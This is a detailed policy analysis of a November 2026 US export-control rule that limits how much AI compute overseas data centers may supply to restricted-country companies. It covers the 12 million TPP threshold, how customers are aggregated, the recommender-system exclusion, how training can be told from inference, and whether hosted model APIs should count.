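The words "direct or indirect" cover supply through intermediaries. If a Malaysian data center rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller rents 800 of them to a developer in Hangzhou, the data center is indirectly supplying the developer. The word "for" extends the test to work done on another company's behalf. A contractor in Singapore that trains a model for ByteDance is using the computing for a restricted-country company, even if ByteDance's staff never connect to the cluster.

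This will be hard for an operator with many resellers. It can look up who owns the companies it bills, but it has to ask those companies about their customers, who may have customers of their own. The knowledge standard protects an operator that asked sensible questions and got false answers, but gives less protection to one that noticed a newly formed reseller ordering $30 million of computing and didn't ask who was paying.

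As BIS describes it, the test also applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, whether or not the customer uses a network. It would therefore probably cover the Chinese engineers who reportedly took hard drives to Malaysia and worked on site, although the definitions in the Remote Access Security Act would not.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

Because TPP is a measure of speed, newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers.

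| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia GB200 | about 40,000 | about 301 |

Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 chips, so just over four racks are enough to reach the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000-chip cluster in Malaysia would be more than 90 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are about seven times the threshold.

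Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the number of operations the chips can do in a second. For 16-bit arithmetic:

12,000,000 × 1 trillion ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

At 40 percent utilization, over the 7.78 million seconds in 90 days, that comes to:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and reported training it on 14.8 trillion word fragments, with about 37 billion weights active for each one. By the AI Diffusion Rule's formula, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster right at the threshold could do that in about 127 days, or about half the time with 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. That cluster had an aggregate TPP of 32.4 million, so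 anyone supplying it to DeepSeek from abroad today would need a license.

DeepSeek-V3 is two years old, however, and leading developers now use far more computing. If the computing used in DeepSeek's training runs had doubled every six to 12 months, the rate Heim and Egan expected for the largest runs, a successor in December 2026 would take between 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster at the threshold would need between 17 months and five and a half years to train it. The cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the figure in several earlier rules and proposals.

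The threshold is well below what a company needs to compete with the leading laboratories in 2026. It is much closer to what a company needed to train a good model in 2024, and with today's better training methods the result would be stronger than DeepSeek-V3. A customer could also use 758 H100s for a lot of smaller work, such as adapting open-weight models or testing ideas before a larger run.

BIS justifies the threshold by saying that this much computing can be used for the "training or running of advanced SI models". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence" under a recent executive order.) That is a reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't explain why BIS chose 12 million instead of 5 million or 50 million. The press release doesn't mention the number.

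The reference to running models makes the choice of threshold harder to understand, because running one copy of a model takes far less than 12 million TPP. A trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold the model with room to spare. A customer with 757 H100s could run 47 copies and still be under the threshold. That would be enough for a team of weapons designers, but not for a popular chatbot. As a limit on running advanced models, the threshold would therefore mainly affect companies that serve large numbers of users.

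The threshold still excludes nearly all small customers when they are counted individually. At the $5 per GPU-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, 758 H100s cost about $91,000 a day, or about $8 million for 90 days. A hospital adapting a model to read scans would not spend that much.

### Pooling customers at one site

Small customers may still trigger the license requirement if BIS adds their compute together. For example, ten unrelated Chinese companies might each rent 80 H100s in the same data center. Each would have about 1.27 million TPP, roughly a tenth of the threshold, but together they would have 800 chips and 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds it. Anyone who knowingly ships chips for this arrangement needs a license if the threshold applies to all restricted-country customers together, but not if it applies to each customer separately.

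BIS's descriptions of the rule leave unclear whether it pools compute across companies or counts each company separately. Its summary refers to data centers that supply significant volumes of compute to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, which suggests pooling. But its description of section 744.24(a)(1) refers to access for "an entity". The law firms differ in the same way. Morrison Foerster refers to computing for "companies", while Wiley refers to computing for "an entity".

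The rule seems more likely to count restricted-country customers together than separately, and a careful operator would assume that it does. It sets its limit for a data center or a group of linked data centers, not for each customer. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted-country customers from the rest, which makes most sense if those customers are counted together.

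Each reading has an awkward result. With pooling, 95 Chinese customers who each rent one eight-chip server put a data center over the threshold, even though they are not training a model together and could be ordinary customers of a public cloud. The operator might have to turn away a small firm because of what other customers are renting. Without pooling, a data center could rent 700 H100s to each of 50 Chinese companies, a total of 35,000 chips, and never need a license. A company could also stay under the threshold by ordering through several subsidiaries, unless BIS combined the orders of all companies with the same ultimate parent, as it had planned to do for the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception.

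The meaning of "providing" computing is similarly uncertain when a customer doesn't use everything it pays for. One company might reserve 800 H100s for a year and keep only 400 busy, while another might reserve none but use 1,000 for a single afternoon. If BIS counts reserved capacity, the first company is over the threshold. If it counts average use, neither is. If it counts peak use, the second is over and the first may not be.

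Reserved capacity is the most practical basis for a license requirement. Before it ships the chips, the seller has to decide whether it needs a license, and at that point the contract is the only evidence of how much the customer will use. BIS's reference to "access" also fits capacity that a customer is entitled to use, even if it doesn't. But customers who pay by the hour have no reservation, and the operator may let them use any free chips in the building. For them, the nearest equivalent is the cap that most cloud companies place on how many chips an account can run at once. An operator could keep its restricted-country customers' combined caps below 12 million TPP, but it would then turn away business even when most of those customers were idle.

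### Linked data centers

BIS adds together the computing that restricted-country companies get across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay under the threshold by putting half of the chips in a second, linked building. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be purely digital, so the buildings don't have to be close to each other.

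For example, an operator might have three data centers near Kuala Lumpur, each with 300 H100s rented to Chinese companies. The rented chips at each site total 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million.

This description fits what cloud companies call a region, a group of data centers, usually around one city, that the provider connects with fast private lines. The provider keeps copies of customers' data in several of the buildings and can move work from one to another if a building loses power. Morrison Foerster lists these features, so a region probably counts as one site even when its buildings are miles apart.

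It is less clear how far the links extend. Large cloud companies also connect their regions, and many customers keep a backup copy of their data in another country. If that is enough to make the sites a unified whole, the 12 million TPP limit would apply to a company's worldwide network. A global cloud company probably has enough Chinese customers to exceed that limit, and it would then need a license for new chips in Frankfurt because of customers in Singapore. A narrower interpretation would require the sites to share the computing work itself, which most regions don't do. Under the broader interpretation, BIS would also have to decide whether computing supplied from a linked site in Virginia counts toward the total, even though shipping chips to Virginia never requires a license.

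Operators can respond by giving restricted-country customers their own chips in a building with no links to the rest of the network. The building's total would then be easy to count and audit. This arrangement would cost more, because the operator couldn't lend idle chips to other customers at busy times, and the Chinese customers would lose the protection of having copies of their work elsewhere. But an operator could get around the rule in much the same way, by spreading its Chinese customers over ten unlinked buildings with 700 H100s each.

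### Dividing an order among operators

A customer can also split its work among several operators. If it rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, it gets 3,500 chips with an aggregate TPP of 55 million, but its order alone would not put any of the five sites over the threshold. The November 2026 threshold applies to each data center separately, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception added up one buyer's purchases from every seller, so no operator has to find out what its customer is renting elsewhere.

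The customer might lose some efficiency in ordinary pre-training, which depends on fast links between the chips. But five clusters could run separate experiments, serve users in different countries or do the inference for a later training stage without exchanging much data. The rule therefore protects better against one large pre-training run than against the same amount of computing split into smaller jobs.

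If the customer connects the five clusters and uses them for a single job, someone could argue that the data centers have become linked because they are sharing a workload at the customer's direction. But the operators might not know, and a license requirement that depends on knowledge does little when each operator sees only an ordinary order for 700 chips and a lot of encrypted traffic.

Splitting an order will be harder in the five countries with their own license requirement. A Malaysian company without a US parent now needs a license for any shipment of controlled chips, so BIS can ask about its customers even if it wants only 500 chips. A customer splitting its order will find it easier to rent chips that were already in Malaysia before November 19, or new ones in a country with no such requirement. Pooling would also make splitting somewhat harder, because operators that already have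 other Chinese customers would have less room for a 700-chip order.

### When the customers change

A data center's customers can change during the years its chips last, so BIS treats a new use of the chips as an in-country transfer. BIS says that if a data center starts providing more than the threshold amount to restricted-country companies after the original export, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" needs a license, even if nobody has moved the chips. Morrison Foerster points out that this holds whether or not the company that has the chips took part in the original sale, so a data center that bought its H100s secondhand has the same duty.

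In its second year, the Japanese cloud company with 2,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a developer in Shanghai. That is 9.5 million TPP and needs no license. Then a company in Shenzhen asks for 200 more. If BIS pools customers, this brings the total to 12.7 million TPP, so the cloud company has to get a license before it accepts the order. Nvidia doesn't need one, because it knew of no Chinese customers when it shipped the chips.

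Some changes would take an operator over the threshold without a new order. If Tencent buys a Singaporean game studio that is renting 900 H100s, the studio's computing starts to count on the day the sale closes, even if its work stays the same. An operator that connects two sites so that they can share work may also go over the threshold, because it has created linked data centers. Companies usually check export rules when they buy or ship equipment, but to comply with this section they also have to check when a customer is sold or an engineer redesigns the network.

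The May 2025 policy statement already treated a new customer as a possible in-country transfer, but only when someone knew that the customer's model was for weapons or military intelligence. Operators rarely know that, but they do know how many chips they are renting out and can usually find out where their customers are headquartered. This makes the November 2026 rule much easier to apply and enforce.

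It still depends on foreign companies applying to a US agency for permission to rent out equipment they own. BIS can penalize violations, but its strongest leverage is over a company's next order of chips, so operators that plan to expand have more reason to comply than those that have already bought all they need. BIS has also warned governments, and according to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences such as import restrictions and new license requirements.

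### Data centers that were already over the threshold

The rule took effect on the day BIS published it, but data centers already supplying more than the threshold amount have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Some shipments that were already on their way have a conditional 30-day exemption.

The 90 days apply only to existing services. If Aolani's H100 leases to ByteDance exceed the threshold, Aolani can continue them until February while it applies for a license. Any planned B200s that had not yet left for Malaysia on November 19 need a license before they go, unless they qualify for the shipping exemption.

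Operators have to "obtain" the license in that time, not just apply for it, and they can't control how quickly BIS works. A company that applies in December and hears nothing by February 17 will have to choose between cutting off a customer and risking its future supply of chips. BIS received similar complaints about uncertainty after its May 2025 warning to foreign data centers, although this time operators can at least apply for a license.

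The penalty for missing the deadline is unusual. BIS says these data centers must get a license or "face future export restrictions", rather than simply saying that continuing would be a violation. One possible reason is that its legal position is weaker for chips that arrived lawfully and still have the same customer. In that case, nobody has exported anything since the rule took effect, and it is hard to call an unchanged use a transfer. BIS can avoid that argument by threatening to block the next shipment, which it clearly has the power to do.

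### Should the threshold be higher or lower?

BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, which the 2018 Act allows. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could revise the rule afterward. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up computing key issues for companies to raise. Few people at BIS may be able to explain those choices, because the agency says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they knew of no earlier BIS rule written this way.

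Moving the threshold by a factor of ten in either direction would have these effects, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization:

| Threshold (TPP) | H100s | Time to match DeepSeek-V3's training | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 76 | 3.5 years | 106 years |
| 12 million | 758 | 4 months | 10.6 years |
| 120 million | 7,580 | 13 days | 13 months |

With a limit of 120 million, the rule would still cover ByteDance's planned cluster, which has at least nine times that much, and operators would have far fewer customers to investigate. But it would no longer cover INF Tech's 2,300 chips, and a customer just under the limit could train something like DeepSeek-V3 in two weeks. A customer that split its order between two operators could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than seven months. That seems like too much computing to leave unlicensed if the purpose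 is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models.

At a limit of 1.2 million, splitting an order would be much harder, since a customer would need ten operators to get the computing it can now get from one. The burden would fall on ordinary renters, because with pooling, ten Chinese companies renting one eight-chip server each would put a data center over the limit.

The current threshold of 12 million TPP is a defensible compromise for a single customer, but it is harder to defend for a whole cloud region, where that total might be one developer's cluster or a hundred unrelated small accounts. BIS could fix this by excluding customers below a minimum size, such as one eight-chip server per ultimate parent, and adding together the compute of everyone above it. The operator would still have to check that the small accounts didn't belong to one company.

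A limit on speed also does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A company could rent 757 H100s permanently and perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. Another company that rented 1,000 for one week would push its data center over the limit while doing about 2.5 percent as much computing. BIS could allow short rentals above the limit, but it would then have to stop customers from renewing them under new names.

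Any threshold BIS picks will also become outdated. The 12 million TPP limit represents the same speed on any chip, but each generation of chips makes that speed cheaper. A rack of 72 GB200s has about 2.9 million TPP. If the TPP of a new rack doubles every two years, a single rack will pass the threshold in a little over four years, and the smallest order that some data centers accept could then require a license. Better training methods will also let customers below the threshold train more capable models.

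## Which uses the November 2026 rule counts

All uses of a customer's computing count toward the 12 million TPP threshold except commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video in a feed or the products on an online shop's front page. If a Chinese company rents 800 H100s in Frankfurt, those chips count whether the company trains a language model, runs a chatbot or simulates the weather.

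In its summary of the rule, BIS says it wants to stop restricted-country companies from using US chips "to train advanced SI models". Its fuller explanation refers to both training and running models, and lists the dangers: more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Most of these require running a model, so the list supports counting inference at least as well as counting training.

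BIS had previously distinguished between the two in its May 2025 policy statement and in its conditions for validated companies under the AI Diffusion Rule. Those conditions, set out in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (2025), also distinguished large-scale training from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. A validated company could fine-tune a covered model if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training.

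The hardware controls have never made this distinction. A seller needs a license to ship ByteDance even one H100, whatever ByteDance plans to do with it. If the rules on remote access should match the hardware controls, as BIS suggests in its press release, then inference should count, but so should running recommendation systems.

### The recommender exclusion

BIS puts 'commercial recommender systems' in single quotation marks, which the EAR use for terms with a special meaning in one provision. It describes them as systems "such as those used by online retailers or social media companies". BIS says it excludes them because "these functions do not pose the same national security threat".

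A typical recommender stores a list of numbers for each user and each item. It compares these lists to find a few hundred items the user might like, then a second model scores and ranks those items. The system keeps learning from what people click, so it needs training as well as inference. The exclusion therefore doesn't fall entirely under either training or inference.

BIS's reason is sound for a system of this kind. A table of shoppers and shoes doesn't help anyone design a missile, and a model that can only rank videos can't write code to break into a network. But a recommender can influence what hundreds of millions of people see, and BIS lists disinformation as a danger. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, and specifically barred the sold business from cooperating with ByteDance on a recommendation algorithm. BIS may have judged that limiting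 chips is a poor way to deal with that problem, since ByteDance already has the algorithm.

BIS's use of the word "functions" suggests that the exclusion depends on what the computing does, not on the customer's industry. Being a social media company does not exempt ByteDance, but the computing behind TikTok's feed may be excluded.

Whether a license is required can depend on whether the operator subtracts that computing from the total. Suppose ByteDance rents 2,000 H100s at one site and uses 1,500 for its feed. The other 500 have an aggregate TPP of 7.9 million, which is under the threshold. If the operator can subtract the 1,500, nobody needs a license. If the exclusion applies only to a site that does nothing else for restricted-country companies, all 2,000 count. Subtraction fits BIS's description better, since BIS says the license requirement doesn't apply to these systems.

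The exclusion also changes whether a provider needs a license when it doesn't know what its customer is doing. Under the May 2025 statement, such a provider usually didn't need one. Now it does if it knows it is supplying restricted-country companies above the threshold, unless it has good reason to believe that the chips will run a recommender.

BIS's description of the due diligence it expects mentions who owns the customer but not what the customer runs. A careful operator would get a written description of the recommender and the number of chips it needs, a contract limiting those chips to that use, and a promise of notice before anything changes. It would also record which chips it assigned to which system. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years. The BIS guidelines for validated companies also required them to log usage, including fine-tuning, and to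 give BIS access to their records on request.

Operators that already had large Chinese customers on November 19 have to decide quickly whether the exclusion covers them, because if it doesn't, they need a license by February 17, 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the interaction between that deadline and the exclusion among the points operators need to consider.

### Three difficult customers

Some recommenders now closely resemble language models. Kuaishou, a Beijing video company, described one in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). OneRec generates the identifiers of the videos to show next, much as a language model generates the next word, instead of finding candidates and then scoring them. Kuaishou trained it on people's viewing histories, so it still can't answer a chemistry question, and BIS's reason for the exclusion fully applies to it.

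A retailer might instead fine-tune a general language model to recommend products, and that model may still be able to write code or explain chemistry. The computing is exempt if the exclusion depends only on how the retailer uses the model, but it counts if the exclusion depends on what the model could do. BIS's stated reason favors an intermediate reading that would exempt a system that can only produce recommendations and count one that holds open-ended conversations with shoppers. An operator that can't see the model can't test it, but it can ask which model the customer started with and what the finished product outputs.

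The second difficult customer uses the same cluster for different work at different times. This is common because demand for online services falls at night. DeepSeek reported in March 2025 that it used all of its inference servers to run models for customers during the day and switched some of those servers to research and training at night. A video company could do the same with its recommender.

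Suppose the company rents 1,500 H100s, recommends videos for 16 hours a day and trains a general model for the other eight. The threshold measures speed, so during those eight hours the site supplies 23.7 million TPP for a use that isn't exempt, even though training uses an average of only 500 chips over the whole day. At 40 percent utilization, the training would total about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, nearly twice what DeepSeek-V3 took. Because the rule also covers changes of use after delivery, the first training session could require a license, and the operator may not be able to tell that the use has changed.

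Alibaba is an online retailer that also develops the Qwen family of general models. Exempting all its computing because it is a retailer would defeat the rule's purpose, but denying the exemption because it also has an AI laboratory would ignore BIS's stated reason. The operator therefore has to divide Alibaba's account between retail work and general model development. That is easy enough if Alibaba keeps the two on separate chips, but some work serves both. For example, a model trained to describe videos so that a recommender can match them to viewers could also describe drone footage. It would be safer to treat such a model as general, because it is useful without the recommender.

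### The case for counting only training

The strongest argument for a training-only rule is that a provider can end inference by cutting off the customer, but can't take back weights the customer has downloaded. Large training runs are also easier to find, because pre-training works best on big clusters in a single building. Inference is easier to split among operators so that each stays below the threshold, so a license requirement for inference would mostly affect companies that hadn't split their orders.

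A rule that counts inference also covers much ordinary business. A Chinese airline's customer service chatbot and a Chinese game company's translation tool both use inference, and a popular one can use a lot of chips. Training-only rules don't restrict these customers. They also avoid restricting rented inference abroad while allowing it in the United States, a combination BIS had ruled out in January 2025.

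### The case for counting inference

The main problem with a training-only rule is that training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts at a problem. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's counting method, generating a word fragment takes about two operations per model weight, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains the model on everything it generates, inference accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

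It takes a much larger share of the time, because chips generate text inefficiently. Suppose they reach 40 percent utilization when adjusting the weights but only 5 percent when generating:

generation time ÷ total time = (2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.05 + 6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 73 percent

A developer with 1,000 H100s would then assign about 730 to generation and 270 to adjusting the weights. All 1,000 have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, but the 270 have 4.3 million. A rule that didn't count generation would miss most of the cluster. The utilization figures are only illustrative, but *Seer* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese developer Moonshot and their colleagues, also found that generation took up most of the time in each round.

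A rule could count generation as training whenever its outputs go into training. But developers also use models to write or rewrite training data, sometimes months before the run that uses it, and at that point the cloud provider would see only a model producing text. The AI Diffusion Rule made developers count synthetic data, but a provider has no comparable way to learn what happens to the text.

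Agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, increase demand for inference and make it more powerful. DeepSeek reported that its models produced 168 billion word fragments in one day in February 2025, on an average of 1,814 H800 chips. At that rate, 757 chips, just below the threshold, would produce about 70 billion a day. If an agent writes a million word fragments to complete a programming task, agents running on those chips could complete 70,000 tasks a day. An intelligence agency looking for flaws in foreign software would find that capacity useful, and it wouldn't need to train a model if it started with an open-weight one.

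Deployment also matters because a model, even one that could plan a cyberattack, can't harm anyone until someone runs it. Counting only training makes sense if the government expects to prevent dangerous models from being built. It makes less sense when capable open-weight models are already available, because the computing power to run them is then one of the few things left to control.

### How computing divides between the two

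Developers publish little about how they divide their computing, but DeepSeek has disclosed enough for a rough comparison. It reported about 2.79 million H800-hours for the final training of DeepSeek-V3. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it reported another 147,000 for turning V3 into DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. In the February 2025 figures, serving customers took about 43,500 chip-hours a day. At that rate, 64 days of serving customers would use as much chip time as V3's final training run.

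The R1 figures are a problem for the threshold as well as for a training-only rule. DeepSeek did the reinforcement learning on 512 H800s in less than 12 days of running time. That cluster has an aggregate TPP of 8.1 million, so a foreign operator could supply it to DeepSeek today without a license under section 744.24. Serving the models took an average of 28.7 million TPP, well over the threshold. In early 2025, the rule would therefore have covered DeepSeek's pre-training and its serving of models to customers, but not the reinforcement learning that made R1 notable.

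OpenAI divided its computing spending differently. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on running models for users and $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest included experiments and unreleased models. A limit on cluster size would cover much of this work that a threshold on the size of a single training run would miss.

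These figures cover two companies and predate the large growth in agents, so they don't establish a typical ratio. A ratio in dollars also isn't quite the same as one in chip-hours. But the figures are enough to reject the assumption that nearly all the computing goes to training. A training-only rule would have exempted more than a quarter of OpenAI's computing in 2024, as well as a DeepSeek service that ran on almost as many chips as were used to train V3.

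### Telling training from inference from outside

A provider could ask customers whether they are training models or running inference, but a customer hiding a training run would say inference. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that a provider can observe without reading the customer's data. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that providers could use technical information they already collect to help recognize large training runs, but called for more research on how well this would work.

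Network traffic can help a provider distinguish training from inference. In pre-training, thousands of chips exchange updates at regular intervals and send little to the outside world. In a public chatbot, traffic arrives from users all day and the chips work in smaller groups, though these groups are growing. DeepSeek's 2025 system spread one copy of its model over 144 chips when generating text, and those chips had to communicate constantly. A provider can still tell 144 chips from 2,048 working in step, but it is harder to tell a large inference group from a small training run. Inference that generates synthetic data is even harder to distinguish from training, because it has no outside users and produces no daily pattern.

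Electricity use also gives a clue to whether chips are being used for training or inference. Patel, Choukse and colleagues measured the power that language models draw in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024). During training, many chips calculate at full power and then wait for one another, so their power use rises and falls together. During inference, a chip's power use jumps briefly while it processes a prompt, then settles at a lower level while it generates the answer. With many users, those jumps happen at different times, so total power use varies less.

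But the power swings from training can damage electrical equipment, so operators have good reason to remove them. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described several ways to do this in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), including batteries, chip settings that smooth out power use, and software that gives waiting chips extra work. A customer could use the last method to hide a training run while appearing to follow good engineering practice. Both papers are about managing electricity, and neither measures how often an observer could correctly identify a customer's work.

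Counters inside the chip are more informative because they record how busy the arithmetic units and memory are. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory (989.5 trillion operations a second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes a second). When it generates text for one user with 16-bit weights, it does only about one operation per byte read, so its memory is busy and its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Training keeps the arithmetic units much busier. The difference shrinks when the chip serves many users at once, because it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Processing long prompts also keeps the arithmetic units busy.

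Tang and colleagues tested a related idea in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). They recorded chip activity, memory use, temperature and power for thousands of labeled jobs on a university computer. Standard methods could usually identify the type of neural network from a one-minute sample. That is encouraging, but the task was to distinguish types of network, not training from inference. The jobs were also small by today's standards, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

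The provider may also be unable to read the performance counters. On a bare machine, the customer controls the operating system through which the provider would normally read them. The provider can measure power and temperature separately, but learns less from them. Customers can also turn on a confidential mode in recent Nvidia chips, which hides their data from the provider and disables the counters.

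Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms. Suppose it is right 95 percent of the time and an operator has 100 customers doing inference and two training large models. The test would flag about five of the first group and probably both of the second, so most of the flagged customers would be doing inference. That is acceptable if the operator only has to ask them a few questions, but such a test is a poor basis for cutting off a customer or deciding that a shipment needs a license. A new shipment also has no activity to measure yet.

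Recommenders raise the same difficulty. Older ones spend much of their time looking up numbers in enormous tables, which gives them a recognizable pattern of memory use. Kuaishou designed OneRec to use chips much more efficiently. The more a recommender resembles a language model, the harder it is to tell from the counters which of the two is running.

### What an operator can check

An operator can reliably find out how many chips a customer has and where it is headquartered, and can usually tell whether thousands of chips are working together on one job. It can also tell whether a service has a steady stream of outside users. It can't reliably tell whether a model is generating text for customers, for a training set or for the next round of reinforcement learning, and for most customers it can't tell what a model is capable of.

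BIS was therefore right to count training and inference together. A trigger that covered only training would depend on a distinction that customers can hide and that reinforcement learning has made much less meaningful. The drawback is that some ordinary chatbots and translation services will need a license. BIS could reduce that burden when it reviews applications, by approving inference for services with many outside users more readily than large jobs with no outside users. Applicants have a reason to provide evidence at that stage, and BIS has time to check it.

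The recommender exclusion works best when the customer keeps the recommender on its own chips. The operator can put those chips on a separate network, record which ones they are, and require the customer to ask before using them for anything else. It can also compare the chips' activity with traffic from the shop or video service they are supposed to support. If 1,500 chips stay fully busy at four in the morning, when most shoppers are asleep, the operator has a reason to ask what the chips are doing. If a customer wants to switch the same chips between recommending and general training, that evidence is no longer available, and the operator should count all of them.

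## Whether access to a hosted model should count

The provider of a hosted model API can see nearly everything a customer does, unlike a provider that rents out bare machines, which can count the customer's chips but can't see the work done on them. The API provider chooses the model, runs it on chips it controls and receives every prompt. But because the customer of a hosted model never controls a chip, it is less clear that the customer is using one in a sense that export law should cover.

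Suppose programmers at a software company in Chengdu send prompts to an American model, which sends back text, mostly code. The company can't load its own programs or weights onto the provider's machines. The company is headquartered in China, so any computing a foreign data center provides to it counts toward the threshold in the November 2026 rule, but it isn't obvious that answering a prompt is providing computing.

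### What the November 2026 rule covers

If the model runs in Virginia, section 744.24 doesn't apply, because nobody has exported the chips. Chinese companies can lawfully do much more than send prompts to a model there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that they may build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The case is harder if the model runs overseas, for example if the American developer runs it in Frankfurt on chips rented from a German operator.

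BIS describes the license requirement as covering data centers that provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to or for a restricted-country company. On a broad reading, the Chengdu company has such access, because the chips do work for it whenever it sends a prompt. BIS also says it wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them. In the January 2026 license conditions, BIS asked only for the names of customers renting infrastructure as a service, so it could have used similarly narrow wording when it described the new section.

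On a narrow reading, the company has access to a model and the American developer has access to the computing. This fits BIS's statement that it is restricting companies' ability to access "advanced SI semiconductors remotely", a phrase that doesn't naturally describe asking a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet. In its press release, BIS also says it wants to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, while promoting American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes. The existing chip controls never restricted a model's answers, so a customer who buys answers isn't getting around them.

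BIS's older advisory opinions favor the narrow reading, but only indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the 2014 opinion concerned what people now call software as a service, meaning finished programs that customers use online. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has found that such a service involves no export if foreign users can't download the software and don't receive its code, a license key or controlled technology. The Chengdu company would normally meet those conditions. But the opinions address whether the service is an export, whereas under section 744.24 the export is the shipment of chips to Frankfurt, and the license depends on what the data center will do with them.

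Wiley's summary refers to a data center that provides "computing power" to an entity, and Morrison Foerster's to one that provides "significant compute" to or for companies. Both phrases fit either reading, because it is unclear whether a model's answer counts as computing power. The narrow reading seems more natural, but a data center operator with much to lose would be unwise to rely on it without asking BIS.

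BIS's guidelines for validated data centers permit API access, but that doesn't settle the question either. Although the permission was still in the EAR in August 2026, it only qualified a restriction on training models covered by entry 4E091, an entry BIS has since removed.

The broad reading would also make it harder for operators to trace their customers' customers. The German operator would need the American developer's customer list to find the Chengdu firm, and the firm might not be on that list if its programmers were using a coding tool from a start-up in Singapore.

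### How much computing the prompts need

Language models read and write text in tokens, or word fragments. At two operations per token for each active parameter (each weight that the model uses for that token), the speed of the chips needed is:

TPP = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters × 16 ÷ utilization ÷ 1 trillion

Suppose the Chengdu company uses 10 billion tokens a day, counting both prompts and answers. That is a lot, but 10,000 programmers could do it if each ran coding agents that used a million tokens a day. Developers of leading American models don't publish the number of active parameters or the utilization of their chips. With an assumed 100 billion active parameters and 10 percent utilization, 10 billion tokens a day is about 115,700 a second, so:

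115,700 × 2 × 100 billion × 16 ÷ 0.1 ÷ 1 trillion ≈ 3.7 million TPP

That is equivalent to about 234 H100s, or a little under a third of the threshold. The company would reach 12 million TPP at about 32 billion tokens a day. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Active parameters (assumed) | Daily tokens to reach 12 million TPP at 5% utilization | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 32 billion | 65 billion | 130 billion |
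| 100 billion | 16 billion | 32 billion | 65 billion |
| 500 billion | 3.2 billion | 6.5 billion | 13 billion |

DeepSeek's February 2025 figures give a rough check on utilization. In one day, its service generated 168 billion tokens and processed about 266 billion prompt tokens that it hadn't already stored. With 37 billion active parameters, this required about 3.2 × 10²² operations, or 21 percent of what its chips could have done in 16-bit arithmetic. A busy service can therefore exceed 10 percent utilization, although one designed for very fast answers may fall below it.

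The result also depends on when the programmers work. If they send all 10 billion tokens during an eight-hour day, the company uses 11.1 million TPP in those hours and none the rest of the time. A small increase in business would take its peak use over the threshold, though its average use would still be far below it.

### Exempting every hosted model

The simplest definition would exempt all hosted models, however much customers use them. The German operator could then ignore the American developer's customers and check only the companies that rent machines directly. A good argument for this is that the developer keeps the weights, can refuse dangerous requests and can close an account at any time. A Chinese company that builds its products on an American model also becomes dependent on an American supplier, while one without access has more reason to buy from a Chinese developer.

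This definition puts no limit on large-scale use. A company could use a hosted model to run agents on the equivalent of 10,000 H100s without a license, even though it would need one to rent the equivalent of 1,000 on new chips from the German operator. If those agents are looking for flaws in foreign software, the people who use that software face much the same risk whether the company rents the chips or the model.

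A broad exemption would also invite sham hosting. ByteDance could give its weights to a friendly company in Singapore, which would run them on 5,000 B200s and sell ByteDance "API access". ByteDance wouldn't load the model itself, but it could use the chips as if it had rented them. An exemption would need to exclude models that the customer or its affiliates supplied, and perhaps require the provider to offer the same model to unrelated customers.

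### Drawing the line at fine-tuning or running code

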